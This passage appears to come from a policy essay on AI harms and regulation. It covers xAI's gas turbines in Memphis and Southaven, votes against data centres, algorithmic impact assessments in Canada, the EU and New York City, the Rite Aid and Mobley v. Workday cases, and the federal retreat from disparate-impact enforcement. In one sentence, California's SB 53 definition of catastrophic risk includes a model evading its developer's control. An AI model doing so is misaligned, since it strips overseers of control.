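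New Jersey's appeal court ruled that neither the state nor a company may exchange "fewer pollution reductions for more jobs and tax rateables" (taxable property), according to ESG Dive. Metal recyclers, who had opposed the rules, wanted regulations that would let them keep contributing to the economy and the environment. They have a point, since recycling has benefits of its own and residents of a poor district may value a nearby job. But the gains and losses may still go to different residents, and one person's job at the plant does not compensate a neighbour whose child has asthma.

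Precaution can also deprive the people it is supposed to protect of benefits. Ten dollars matters more to a poor family than to a rich one, and a free chatbot may be most useful to someone who cannot afford a lawyer. The case for a lower threshold weakens or disappears if the savers are as poor as the people at risk (see the last two rows of the table). Anyone who weights harms to poor people should therefore weight benefits to them in the same way.

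Sometimes it may be better to allow the tool and make its users pay for mistakes. At a 10% chance of harm, a $3 charge per user would raise $300,000, which equals the expected loss, and leave each user $7 better off. The company would also need insurance, because the bill would be either nothing or $3 million. The scheme would not work for harms that money cannot repair.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

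The data centres that run AI models have brought these arguments back to local pollution. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened one called Colossus in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. The neighbourhoods nearby are mostly Black and poor, and already had bad air. The company powered the site with gas turbines before applying for the required permits. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal campaign group, published thermal images of more than 30 turbines running without permits, according to Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'*. County officials said the turbines did not need permits, but in July they approved 15. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI was spending $35 million on an electricity substation and $80 million on a water recycling plant to support the local utility.

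Early measurements did not show a large increase in pollution across the area. In *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, Namuun Batbaatar and colleagues at the University of Memphis used the company's own emissions figures to estimate that the turbines raised fine particle pollution in two neighbourhoods by about 1%. Satellite data showed no significant change, and two days of monitoring on the ground broadly agreed with their model. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working for TIME, found that nitrogen dioxide had risen by 3% on average, but that its peak level right beside the site had risen by 79%. These results are compatible because the two groups studied different pollutants at different distances. Cumulative-impact laws are meant for places like this, where particle levels were already above the national limit before the 1% increase.

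The evidence about xAI's second site, Colossus 2, is much worse for the company. To power it, xAI put turbines just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and had 69 there by August 2026. Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* that two satellites detected the pollution. Between April and July, nitrogen dioxide near the turbines was about 50% higher than in the same months of the previous two years. None of the 655 other urban locations they compared had such an unusual increase since 2020. The pollution grew as xAI added turbines and spread downwind, and nearby power stations emitted far too little to explain it.

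About 116,000 people live in the affected area. Of these, 76% are Black and two-thirds live in Tennessee. The nearest official monitor for nitrogen dioxide is about 25 kilometres away, so residents would have had no official measurements to use if they had been required to prove the pollution that way.

Qiang and colleagues estimate that the turbines cause 4.4 premature deaths a year, a loss they value at $49 million. Their estimate comes from a model that assumes the turbines emit 216 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour. Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) used satellite data and a different method in *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* and arrived at 870 kilograms an hour. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, that would mean about 18 deaths a year. Continuous monitors could resolve the discrepancy, but Mississippi does not require them on the temporary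 turbines.

Gauld and colleagues also calculated that emissions were about 19 times what they would expect under a March 2026 permit for 41 permanent turbines at the site. The comparison shows how much cleaner the power could be, but it does not prove a breach, because the permit covers different machines. Most of the temporary turbines lack selective catalytic reduction, which removes nitrogen oxides from exhaust. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fitting it to those that lack it would prevent 88% of the deaths.

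Whether the equipment is worth its cost depends on whose losses a regulator counts. If damage in every state counts, the equipment prevents damage worth 1.49 to 1.62 times its cost on a new turbine that runs for 30 years. If Mississippi counts only damage within its own borders, the ratio falls to between 0.27 and 0.29, because more than 80% of the deaths occur elsewhere. This gives Tennessee's residents a weight of zero. Even if Mississippi doubled the weight on its own residents' losses, the ratio would stay below 0.6, so the result depends more on whose losses count than on how much weight they get.

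The ratio also depends on the length of time considered. Over a single year it is only about 0.18, even with every state included. In July 2025, Mississippi's regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and each would stay less than 12 months. The regulator reviewed the turbines one at a time, although successive arrivals will have kept the site in use for nearly two years. It also left out the trailer-mounted turbines when it reviewed the permanent plant.

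The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI in April 2026 over gas turbines in Mississippi, asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. xAI replied that it had relied on the regulator's advice. On 30 October a federal judge refused to dismiss the case and ruled that the turbines were not exempt as "mobile sources" (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The court has not yet decided whether xAI is liable.

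Scientists already know that nitrogen oxides damage health, so cleaning up these turbines is prevention. Precaution applies when a town has to decide on a proposed data centre before anyone has chosen its power supply.

### Votes and moratoria

Many towns have voted to restrict data centres rather than take the risk. In the elections of 3 November 2026, local voters in 10 states considered 41 measures on data centres, and all but one went against the industry (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts. One Wisconsin community will now require voter approval for any development that costs more than $450 million. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns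 Reject Projects*, traces much of the opposition to the Black-led groups that challenged xAI in Memphis. Jamil Davis, an organiser with Black Voters Matter in Florida, called the location of data centres "an environmental justice issue".

The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where a company is building a multibillion-dollar data centre. Its voters rejected a rule for future large projects by 325 to 105 (Greenwood 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The rule would have required an independent technical review, a public hearing and written findings based on substantial evidence before the city approved a project. It was closer to what the Wingspread participants wanted than a blanket ban, because a developer with good evidence could still have built a data centre. The mayor, who opposed the rule, denied that the vote was simply a referendum on data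 centres.

Some politicians want wider halts. Seattle already has a moratorium. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during the campaign for one lasting until the legislature could pass restrictions. Senator Bernie Sanders and more than 230 environmental groups separately called for a national moratorium in December 2025.

Voters complained about noise, water use and electricity bills as well as pollution. Bills also depend on fuel prices and grid repairs, so a higher bill alone is not enough to determine how much of the increase a data centre caused. The cost to taxpayers is easier to estimate. The research group Good Jobs First projects that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centres will cost almost $3.3 billion (cited in Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*), though Texas could end the exemption without stopping construction.

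A local vote lets the people who would live with a data centre decide how much their losses should count, as the delegates in 1991 wanted, but it does not make them consider anyone else. If Piqua's ban sends a developer to a poorer town with less power to refuse, the pollution will move there too, and Piqua's voters will have treated that town roughly as Mississippi treated Tennessee.

A national moratorium would prevent this within the United States, but with a much bigger downside, because it would also stop data centres with clean power in places that want them. Qiang and colleagues propose a narrower remedy, an emission standard that applies to a turbine wherever it goes. Companies could keep building, but they could not avoid paying for clean equipment by moving a turbine every year or parking it across a state line.

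## Impact assessment before deployment

Towns that vote on a data centre have to judge it before it is built, often with little information. An impact assessment, a published study of likely harms and remedies, is supposed to provide that information. For algorithms, these assessments have become the critics' main tool for use before deployment. A government can reasonably demand one on very little evidence of danger, because a study is usually much less burdensome than a ban. How far an assessment restrains anyone depends on what happens after it is written.

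### From motorways to algorithms

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) developed the idea at AI Now in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, a guide for public agencies. They modelled it on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US federal agencies to study how a proposed project, such as a motorway, would affect the "quality of the human environment". US courts have held that an agency may proceed even if its study predicts damage. Reisman and colleagues admitted that the law had not solved environmental degradation, but credited it with making officials more sensitive to the environment and keeping the public informed.

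They proposed the following steps for algorithms:

1. The agency publishes its definition of an "automated decision system".
2. It discloses each system it has or wants, with its purpose, reach and timetable.
3. It looks for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and plans how to deal with them.
4. It explains how outside researchers will be able to examine the system in use.
5. It invites comments from the public.
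6. People who find the assessment inadequate can challenge it.
7. The agency renews the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

The definition in the first step has to be broad enough to cover software that assigns children to schools, but not so broad that an official has to file an assessment for running a spell-checker over her notes. Reisman and colleagues also wanted to cover systems that an agency gets for free. The data company Palantir had donated its software to the New Orleans police, which made the arrangement less visible to the city council. After journalists exposed it, the mayor's office let the contract expire.

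Reisman and colleagues feared that agencies might treat assessments as a formality, so they included the sixth step. It would let members of the public challenge a poor assessment before an oversight body or a court, and stop the agency from using a system that "fails to benefit affected communities". An agency would therefore have to be ready to show that its system did some good. This requirement goes well beyond environmental review, in which a motorway's planners only have to show that they studied the harm.

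### How Canada scores a system

Canada's federal government has required impact assessments since 2019 under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The directive covers systems that departments use to make, or help make, decisions affecting a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. The department fills in a questionnaire when it starts designing the system and again before launch, then publishes the final results. It must consult its own lawyers, but consulting groups outside government is optional, though it earns points.

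The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. A department that gets at least 80% of the safeguard points can take 15% off its risk score. The result, as a percentage of 169, puts the system at one of four levels. The table shows some of the duties at each level under the directive's 2023 text. Where the directive requires expert review, a department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

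| Level | Score | Expert review | Final decision | Who must approve the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | Can be automated | Nobody |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | Can be automated | Nobody |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A human | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A human | The Treasury Board |

Suppose a system scores 90 points for risk, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. A human must then make the final decision, and the deputy head, the department's most senior official, must approve the system. If the department also earns 62 points for safeguards, the risk score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to Level II, where neither requirement applies. Safeguards can therefore remove the only step at which someone could have refused permission, though good safeguards are a reason for some leniency.

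Officials who don't know the answer to a question must choose the lowest-scoring option. A precautionary questionnaire would require the highest-scoring one, since the principle was meant for cases where the harm is uncertain. The instruction also gives departments a reason not to investigate. If two teams planned identical systems, the one that had studied the effects on disabled people might face stricter duties. Arcuri wanted firms to demonstrate safety in order to remove this kind of incentive.

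### An unemployment system at Level I

Employment and Social Development Canada runs the country's unemployment insurance. When new information arrives about a claim, officials have to recalculate the benefit, which creates about 300,000 tasks a year. The department developed a model that predicts whether the benefit in an old claim will rise, fall or stay the same. Officials can then close the claims that need no change and concentrate on the others.

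Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an older version of the questionnaire, gave the system 30 points for risk. Questions about data accounted for 18 of them, including 4 for using personal information and 4 for connecting to other IT systems. The questions on rights, equality, health, economic interests and the environment added only 5, because officials answered "little to no impact" to each one, which is worth one point.

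This put the system at Level I, so the department did not need an expert review, a notice to claimants or anyone's approval. It still had to publish a general explanation of the system and meet the duties that apply at every level, such as testing for bias and telling people how to challenge a decision.

Officials justified the low economic rating by writing that the model identified claims with no change in benefits 90% of the time. They recognised that the worst error would be to close the claim of someone who was owed more money, but did not estimate how often this would happen. It may not be possible to work this out from the 90% figure. If 80,000 of 100,000 claims need no change and the model correctly identifies 72,000 of them, the rate is 90% whether it wrongly marks 1,000 or 10,000 of the other 20,000 claims as needing no change.

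The department planned random checks, and officers would recalculate a claim if the person asked about it. But someone who doesn't know that a model sorted their claim has little reason to ask, and at Level I the department did not have to post a notice.

Many of the written answers were poor. Officials used the same two sentences about reducing the backlog to answer six questions, including why the effects on people's rights would be small. They used one sentence about officers' workload to explain the effects on both health and ecosystems. They also wrote that the system would interface with other IT systems, and later that it had no connection to any, a contradiction that a competent reviewer would probably have noticed.

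### What applicants for Canadian visas experienced

Departments had published 22 assessments by August 2024, nearly half of them about immigration (Kaye 2024, *AI Governance on the Ground*). One covers the models that the immigration department, IRCC, uses to sort applications for temporary visas. The models also automatically approve the eligibility part of some straightforward applications (IRCC, *Question Period Note*), but only an officer can refuse a visa. IRCC first used them for China and India in 2018 and added a model for all other countries in January 2022.

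The system is at Level II, which requires an expert review. The review IRCC published dates from 2018, before the directive existed. IRCC acknowledged in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) that the review did not cover everything in the directive.

Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the filing with 3,227 Reddit posts about Canadian immigration. IRCC had rated the system's effect on rights as "little to no impact", partly because the models could approve applications but not refuse them. IRCC described many safeguards, such as tests for bias, but often did not publish the documents. On Reddit, applicants guessed at how much money they needed to show and compared waiting times. One person who was expecting a baby in November wanted her parents there, but worried that another refusal would hurt their future chances.

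A visa that arrives late may be useless to someone in that position, yet Das and colleagues found that the filing did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. The posts are weaker evidence about the models themselves, because only about 5% specifically concerned temporary visas and applicants rarely mentioned the algorithm. They don't show whether it delayed a particular case. IRCC had consulted academics, immigration lawyers and the privacy commissioner's office. If it had also asked applicants, it might have discovered before launch that waiting was a problem.

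Compliance started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* cited an early newspaper report that departments had submitted only one assessment, which came from the Treasury Board itself. In November 2025 the government released a register of AI systems, which Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed in *Bureaucratic Silences*. The register lists 409 systems, compared with 22 assessments the year before. The difference does not measure lawbreaking, because government staff use 86% of the listed systems internally, and many probably make no decisions about the public. Das, Tessono and colleagues were more concerned that the register describes the technology but omits how officials use their discretion, so a reader can learn that a system exists without learning how to contest it.

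### Audits in New York City and delay in Colorado

Since July 2023, New York City has let employers use an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions only if an independent auditor has tested it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the women's "impact ratio" is 30/40, or 0.75. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

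In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that 18 had posted audits. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a tool the law covers, and employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered. An employer with an embarrassing audit therefore has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 New York's state comptroller reported that the city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases.

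Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require organisations to assess the risk of discrimination every year if they use AI for important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and loans. Governor Jared Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it. They couldn't agree on a rewrite, and in August 2025 they postponed the law's start from February to June 2026. The delay is evidence of political resistance but doesn't show how well assessments work.

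### General-purpose models and the EU's rights assessment

The company that trained the model underlying a hiring tool may not know how an employer will use the tool, though the employer may. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act regulated systems mainly by their use, which left a gap for models with no fixed purpose. In April 2023, weeks after the DAIR statement, *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”* (Gebru, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) called on the EU to close this gap.

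Gebru, Hanna and colleagues argued that a business adapting someone else's model usually cannot inspect the training data or correct problems in the original model. The developer can, so they wanted it to have duties from the development stage onwards. A version of the EU's AI Act backed by EU governments would have let developers escape most duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions. The group objected that this would pass responsibility to smaller companies with less money and less access to the model. It wanted rigorous scrutiny before release, but warned that no existing test captured the whole range of harms and that narrow tests could produce a "superficial checkbox exercise".

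Their brief was more precautionary than the DAIR statement. They cited documented harms, such as models that produced hate speech and leaked personal information, but also feared that adapted models could cause harm in "unanticipated ways". Since nobody can list every future use, they wanted developers and regulators to address risks in the model itself. Advocates focused on catastrophic risk use similar reasoning when they call for testing powerful models before anyone has misused them.

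The final Act, adopted in 2024, gave developers of general-purpose models their own duties, including publishing a summary of their training data. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

The Act separately requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some organisations that use high-risk systems. They include public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, they must describe:

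- how, how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what harm those people may suffer
- how humans will oversee it
- what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain

They must notify the national regulator of the results, but do not have to wait for its approval. This duty was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing it, along with other rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 at the latest.

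Civil-society groups have asked for stronger assessments. Russo Botero and Scott (2025), in *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act*, call for public participation in the assessments and enough transparency to make oversight effective. After testing a similar assessment, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published a report recommending better coordination between public bodies, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm. Sharing assessments would save work, but it could spread one municipality's mistakes to the rest.

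### Can it be more than paperwork?

The organisation that wants to use a system usually writes the assessment, so it has an interest in a low score. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes Canada's version as a checklist. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) criticises a Canadian filing on a tool that assesses employee reviews because its yes/no questions left no room to elaborate. The questions on safeguards asked whether the department had a documented process for unexpected effects but did not ask which design choices might cause them.

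A short calculation gives an idea of when an assessment is worth doing. Suppose it costs A, and without it a harm of size H has probability p. The assessment finds a real problem with probability d, and a finding leads someone to fix the problem with probability s. The assessment is then worth its cost if

p > A/(d × s × H)

With A = 1, H = 100, and d and s both one half, the harm must have a probability above 4%. If only one finding in ten leads to a fix, the threshold rises to 20%. If nobody ever acts on the findings, no probability of harm is high enough. (The formula leaves out any benefit from officials thinking more carefully while they fill in the form.)

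Defenders of assessments propose three improvements. One is independent review, because reviewers may find problems that a government department missed or preferred not to mention. But the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* tells departments to select their own reviewers. A reviewer who hopes for more work may go easy on the department, so it would be better for someone else to choose.

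Publication lets outsiders look for mistakes too. Anyone can now read the contradictory answers about the unemployment system, which would have stayed hidden if Canada had let the department keep its assessment private. People can also give their views before a decision is final. In San José, California, a pilot used computer vision to spot potholes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people might be living in. Data & Society's *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* describes work with the city on a process that would let community groups respond to the pilot and influence its scope.

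The third improvement is a power to stop the system, which raises s. San Francisco's supervisors have this power over surveillance equipment, because departments need their approval to buy it. In Canada, only systems at Levels III and IV need approval, and it comes from within the same government. If no one can refuse a system, critics have to rely on embarrassment or a lawsuit, which usually come after the system is in use. AI Now's later preference for bans and for approval like that required for drugs makes sense if assessments rarely lead anyone to change their plans.

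### Similar documents for catastrophic risk

Catastrophe-focused advocates have won laws that require similar documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require published frameworks and incident reports from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Independent audits are one of the remedies harm-focused critics want for ordinary systems.

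| Rule | Who must file | What triggers it | Who can refuse permission in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now's 2018 proposal | Public agencies | Automated decisions about the public | An oversight body or court, after a challenge |
| Canada's directive | Federal departments | Decisions affecting rights, privileges or interests | The deputy head or Treasury Board, at Levels III and IV |
| EU rights assessment | Public bodies and some companies | Certain high-risk uses | Nobody |
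| New York City's hiring law | Employers | Automated screening for jobs and promotions | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers of the most powerful models | Catastrophic risk | Nobody |

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. A hiring tool that turned away qualified women one at a time would not meet this definition, however many it rejected. Canada's questionnaire would cover such a tool if the government used it, but the questionnaire is designed to assess decisions about individual people and would be a poor way to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

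## Enforcing consumer and civil-rights law against AI harms

When nobody can refuse a system in advance, the people it harms have to rely on laws that apply afterwards. Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC put the enforcement of existing law first in their August 2023 programme. Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rohit Chopra of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), Charlotte Burrows of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and Kristen Clarke of the Justice Department's civil rights division had taken a similar position in a joint statement on 25 April that year, summarised in Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC, DOJ, CFPB and EEOC Release Joint Statement on Enforcement*. They wrote that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for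 Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023). Khan said, "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books." In the CFPB's announcement (2023), Burrows promised to keep AI from becoming a "high-tech pathway to discrimination".

The statement created no new duties. A bank cannot legally refuse a loan because the applicant is a woman, whether a person or software makes the decision. But the older statutes make no special provision for AI, so agencies can act only on harms those statutes already cover, and they normally have to prove their case.

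### Unfair and deceptive practices

The FTC's main power comes from a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. A company that advertises a product as "bias-free" without testing it can break this rule even if the product later turns out to be fair.

A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions, which Congress wrote into the law in 1994:

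1. It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
2. Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
3. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The third condition resembles the comparison behind the decision threshold p* = C/H, because the FTC has to consider what people would lose if the practice stopped. The FTC bears the burden of proof, whereas Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC wanted to put it on companies.

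The best-known use of the unfairness test against AI is the Rite Aid case. Between 2012 and 2020 the pharmacy chain used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier thefts. When the software reported a match, staff might follow the customer, order them to leave or call the police. According to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023), Rite Aid had not assessed the system's accuracy or bias, and used it disproportionately in neighbourhoods where the largest group was not white.

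The FTC's complaint against Rite Aid described one entry on the company's facial recognition watch list that set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles. No one person could have visited all those shops in that time, so many of the alerts must have been false. Staff searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. Women and people of colour were especially likely to be misidentified, according to the FTC's *Rite Aid Banned from Using AI Facial Recognition* (2023).

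Mayer Brown's *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023) describes the FTC's two charges against Rite Aid, which were unfair use of facial recognition and poor protection of customers' personal information. The second also broke a 2010 order. Rite Aid settled in December 2023 without paying a fine. It agreed not to use facial recognition for surveillance for five years, and to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology* explains that if the company wanted to use such systems later, it would need a programme to monitor their risks.

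The settlement came three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system, too late to help the customers its staff had wrongly accused. It also barred the company from using even an accurate system for five years. But Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the ban no longer has any effect. The settlement now serves only as a warning to other retailers about what the FTC expected them to test.

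The FTC has also made companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had trained on users' photos without proper consent. In 2022 WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy any algorithms it had built with data collected from children without their parents' permission, and to pay $1.5 million.

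Deletion can deter a company that would treat a fine as an ordinary expense. If a model is worth $20 million, a $1.5 million fine leaves its owner $18.5 million ahead. But these orders depended on how a company got its data, not on how dangerous its model was. They could force a company to delete a harmless model, and they didn't cover harmful models trained on lawfully obtained data.

### Discrimination without intent

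Civil-rights law prohibits treating people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. Some civil-rights laws also prohibit practices that appear neutral but put one group at an unjustified disadvantage, which lawyers call disparate impact.

Suppose an employer's software marks down applications with a gap in employment, and more women than men have taken time out to raise children. If 1,000 men and 500 women apply, and the software forwards 300 of the men and 90 of the women, the selection rates are 30% for men and 18% for women. The women's impact ratio, which New York City's auditors also calculate, is their rate divided by the men's, or 0.6. Under the EEOC's Uniform Guidelines of 1978, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. If the software had forwarded women at the men's rate, another 60 would have gone through. A gap this large would arise by chance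 less than one time in a million.

The employer can still win by showing that the rule relates to the job and is necessary for the business. It has little defence if, for instance, people with gaps in employment do the job just as well. An employer that justifies its rule may still lose if an applicant identifies a less discriminatory alternative that it refused to adopt. The applicant has to prove the disparity and the employer then has to justify its practice, which is close to the shared burden of proof that Arcuri recommended.

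It also suits AI because it doesn't require finding a motive in a statistical model. But the calculation needs four numbers, and a rejected applicant typically knows only about their own rejection.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs with companies that used Workday's screening software and was rejected for all of them. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging that its tools had a disparate impact based on race, age and disability (Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025)). Workday replied that it was only a supplier and that the employers made the decisions. More than 11,500 organisations use its software.

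In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer’s Own Settings*, explains the judge's reasoning with the example of a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out everybody over 40, the company that sold it is not responsible, because its product takes no part in the decision. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others, which is traditionally part of hiring.

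Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a group action in May 2025, and more than 15,000 people have joined. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California's civil-rights law. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that an employer's agent can be directly liable under the California law for its own discrimination. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that on 6 July Lin refused to allow Workday an early appeal of her ruling that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law.

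The applicants want to add much larger classes covering race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the existing age group, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, about four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminates.

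One reason is that the applicants have struggled to get evidence. They asked for the results of Workday's bias tests, but in May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that lawyer-client privilege protected the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood conclude in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that companies should run bias tests under their lawyers' direction. The advice is sensible for a company that fears a lawsuit, but following it keeps the results from the people best placed to use them. New York City's hiring law at least requires employers to publish a summary of their audits.

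The applicants also asked for records of the people Workday's software had assessed. Beeler refused this too, because the records belong to the employers. Some employers had meanwhile told the applicants to get the records from Workday. In July 2026 the court rejected the argument that Workday possesses the records because they are stored on its servers. Workday keeps them in password-protected accounts that its contracts forbid it from opening freely.

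According to Workday, the data the applicants obtained contains no ages, so their expert did not analyse age and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. An earlier order, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), shows that the applicants had asked for data on the groups people belonged to in Workday's bias evaluations. Workday answered that no such data existed, and the court accepted that answer.

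Workday also argues that applicants who joined the age-discrimination case report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the software is fair, because people who got the job would have had little reason to join. If half of older applicants passed the first stage without the feature and only a quarter passed with it, a researcher who talked only to those who failed would still find that both groups of employers appeared to reject everybody. A useful comparison would include successful applicants and younger ones.

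None of this shows that Workday's tools discriminate. The applicants' lawyers may have caused part of the delay. Lin said in January 2026 that they appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". But if 15,000 people acting together cannot easily find out what the software did, a single applicant has almost no chance of finding out.

Beeler did order Workday to hand over its EEO-1 reports, annual counts of a company's workers by race and sex, because Workday uses the same tools for its own hiring. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending these reports after 60 years. In *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, Greene (2026) reports the EEOC's argument that enforcement does not require the data and that collecting it burdens employers.

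### The federal retreat

The EEOC had supported Mobley in 2024, citing AI guidance that it later deleted (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, 2025). In April 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop pursuing disparate-impact claims wherever they could. *EEOC To Close Investigations Of Disparate Impact Discrimination* (Paretti, 2025) reported that the EEOC would close almost all charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September. The agency also eliminated the jobs of many statisticians and labour economists (Seyfarth, *EEOC-Initiated Litigation*, 2026). A future president could reverse the policy in a day, but replacing those experts would take much longer.

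Lenders have also gained more freedom from federal enforcement. In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit, effective 21 July (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). It had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026). It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination (Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). A lender's model can learn to penalise Black applicants without any of its staff intending it, so there may be no such evidence.

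On 9 June the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate-impact law was unconstitutional. The FTC gave up disparate-impact cases in August, arguing that they exceeded its authority and effectively forced companies to make race-based decisions, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC was close to withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

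The worry about race-based decisions has some basis, since an employer afraid of a low ratio might quietly raise one group's scores until the ratio looks safe. But the employer could instead respond without considering any applicant's race, either by removing a criterion that does not predict job performance or by keeping one that does and defending it in court.

The retreat changes who enforces the law more than what the law prohibits. The Office of Legal Counsel advises the government, but its advice does not bind the courts. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) explains that Congress's employment statute remains in force and that individuals and states can still sue. Disparate-impact liability also survives in housing and under many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*. However, private plaintiffs lack the investigative staff of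 a federal agency.

### State enforcement

In December 2025 Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The department set it up in January 2026. The order also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. It criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination on the grounds that it might make developers falsify their models' results.

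An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and states kept legislating. Illinois passed its requirement for independent audits in July. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. State attorneys general can also use consumer and civil-rights laws that do not mention AI, which the task force would find harder to attack as AI regulation.

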